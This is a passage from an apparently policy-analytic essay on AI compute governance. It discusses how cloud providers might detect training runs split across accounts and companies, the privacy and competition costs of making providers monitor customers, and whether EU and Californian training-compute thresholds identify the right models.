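A duty that depends on knowledge could also encourage a company to measure less so that it knows less. Under BIS's guidance to exporters, which addresses a similar problem, warning signs create a duty to inquire, and a company cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding relevant information. This does not require a company to install meters or calculate each customer's compute.

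The data-centre programme's reporting duty is narrow. Its inventories help BIS establish whether exported chips are still in the authorised place, but they don't record what the chips computed. The twice-yearly reports could therefore be complete and accurate without showing whether a training run had crossed a compute threshold.

### Recognising one run across accounts and providers

When a developer divides a training run among several accounts or cloud companies, each provider sees only part of the total compute. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could usually recognise a divided run if they kept and shared a few kinds of record.

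| Record | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Verified identity of the customer | Whether several accounts belong to the same organisation |
| Hardware and dates | Whether jobs overlapped or followed one another |
| Estimated operations | The combined total if the jobs were parts of one run |
| Traffic within and beyond each cluster | Whether the jobs could have exchanged the necessary data |
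| Likely type of work | Which jobs to compare in the first place |

Providers would report jobs above a certain size to one another or to a central body. They could use customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy, but the identifiers would have to match across providers. Otherwise, the central body could not combine a customer's records from different providers.

Identity checks need to cover more than a name and a payment card. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters collect information about owners and subsidiaries in high-risk cases, and cloud companies could do the same. This would help identify related companies, although Avellar and Grunewald warn that people can hide ownership behind complicated corporate structures. Jobs must also be reportable at a size well below the legal threshold, or the central body might never learn about the parts of a job that has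 been split up.

Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be capable of frontier training, so a central body would have few sources to combine. Training usually takes about 100 days, and they assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months because a model that takes much longer may be out of date. They would consider detection effective if it forced a hidden run to take three years or more, even though such a run would still be possible.

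Seferis and Fist base their case on a careful analysis of scenarios, not a trial with several providers' records. They assume that providers can estimate the number of operations and recognise training, but the earlier evidence supports this only under some conditions. A provider of bare-metal machines may lack the necessary counters, and training methods that need little communication weaken the evidence from traffic between sites. Seferis and Fist describe report sharing as only partly in place and expect the main obstacle to be political, because governments in different regions would have to agree on a common procedure.

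Pooling records also risks treating unrelated work as a single training run. If a large company trained two models on similar hardware at different sites in consecutive months, the dates, owner and hardware would match those of one divided run. Transferring an ordinary dataset between the sites could strengthen the resemblance. The company could resolve the question with a checkpoint record showing where the second run began, if the regulator had some way to check it.

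### Whether providers should do the monitoring

Heim and colleagues support giving compute providers a larger role because regulators often depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and those companies may have growing reasons to obscure the facts. They propose that providers protect AI systems from theft and attack, keep records, verify customers' activities, and restrict access when customers break the rules.

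Governments already use private companies to help enforce the law. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in some cases, banks keep records to help stop money laundering, and cloud companies have duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

The comparison with banks works better for record-keeping than for enforcement. A bank knows the amount of a transfer, whereas a compute provider often has to infer how much computing a customer did and may not know which model it produced. If training is rare, most of a classifier's alarms could be false, so it would be hard to justify cutting off a customer because of one. A provider could reasonably ask the customer for records first and leave any penalty to a regulator with access to those records.

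The most direct objection is privacy. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold most of the information they would need and would not have to read code or data. This answer is good for invoices and hourly totals but weaker for detailed network records. *LLMPrism* used such records to reconstruct settings that customers kept private, and packet sizes can reveal the subject of a chatbot conversation. A rule could limit the risk by specifying what is measured, in how much detail, and how long the provider can keep the measurements.

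Cloud companies may also object that monitoring would lose them business, because foreign customers, particularly public bodies, might prefer a supplier that did not report to the US government. Heim and colleagues recognise this concern and call for common international standards, partly because developers could otherwise move their work to countries with weaker oversight. They expect limited effects on competition, since their proposal targets customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

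That expectation depends on how cautiously providers screen their customers. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100-hour and 34% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $17 million and one of 10²⁶ about $165 million. Both fit the description. But a provider that assumed customers were running 8-bit arithmetic at full speed would start asking about the European threshold when a bill reached about $3 million. This could affect many more customers than those with reportable models.

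A provider may also have a financial interest in the developer it monitors. Some leading AI companies own their data centres, and others have close partnerships with cloud companies. Heim and colleagues want the rules to treat internal use as compute provision, so that a company could not avoid them by claiming that its own AI division is not a customer. This would close a gap in coverage but would not make the provider independent of the developer.

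### Whether training compute is the right measure

Even perfect monitoring would be of limited use if the threshold identified the wrong models. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's laboratory, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer models can outperform older ones many times their size. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and training totals do not include that compute.

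The European Commission accepts that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It defends the measure as practical because one number combines the size of the model with the amount of data. Developers can also estimate that number fairly easily, even before training, when there is no finished model to test.

The AI Act also provides ways to correct for models that the threshold wrongly includes or misses. A developer above the threshold can present evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. These options address Hooker's objection better than a fixed number alone. However, a developer above the threshold has the burden of proof and must meet its obligations while the Commission considers the case. It cannot avoid those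 obligations by arguing that it has already reduced the risks.

They do less to stop the threshold itself from becoming outdated. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

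LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update. He expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the following months. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

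The choice of threshold affects how useful provider monitoring is. Raising the European figure to 10²⁶ would reduce the number of customers to investigate and make billing records a better first filter. It might also exclude smaller models with dangerous capabilities, the kind of error that worries Hooker. If regulators relied on capability tests instead, provider records could still help them find large training runs and check whether developers had declared them. Regulators would then have to test the models, because chip-hours, power and network traffic do not measure what a model can do.
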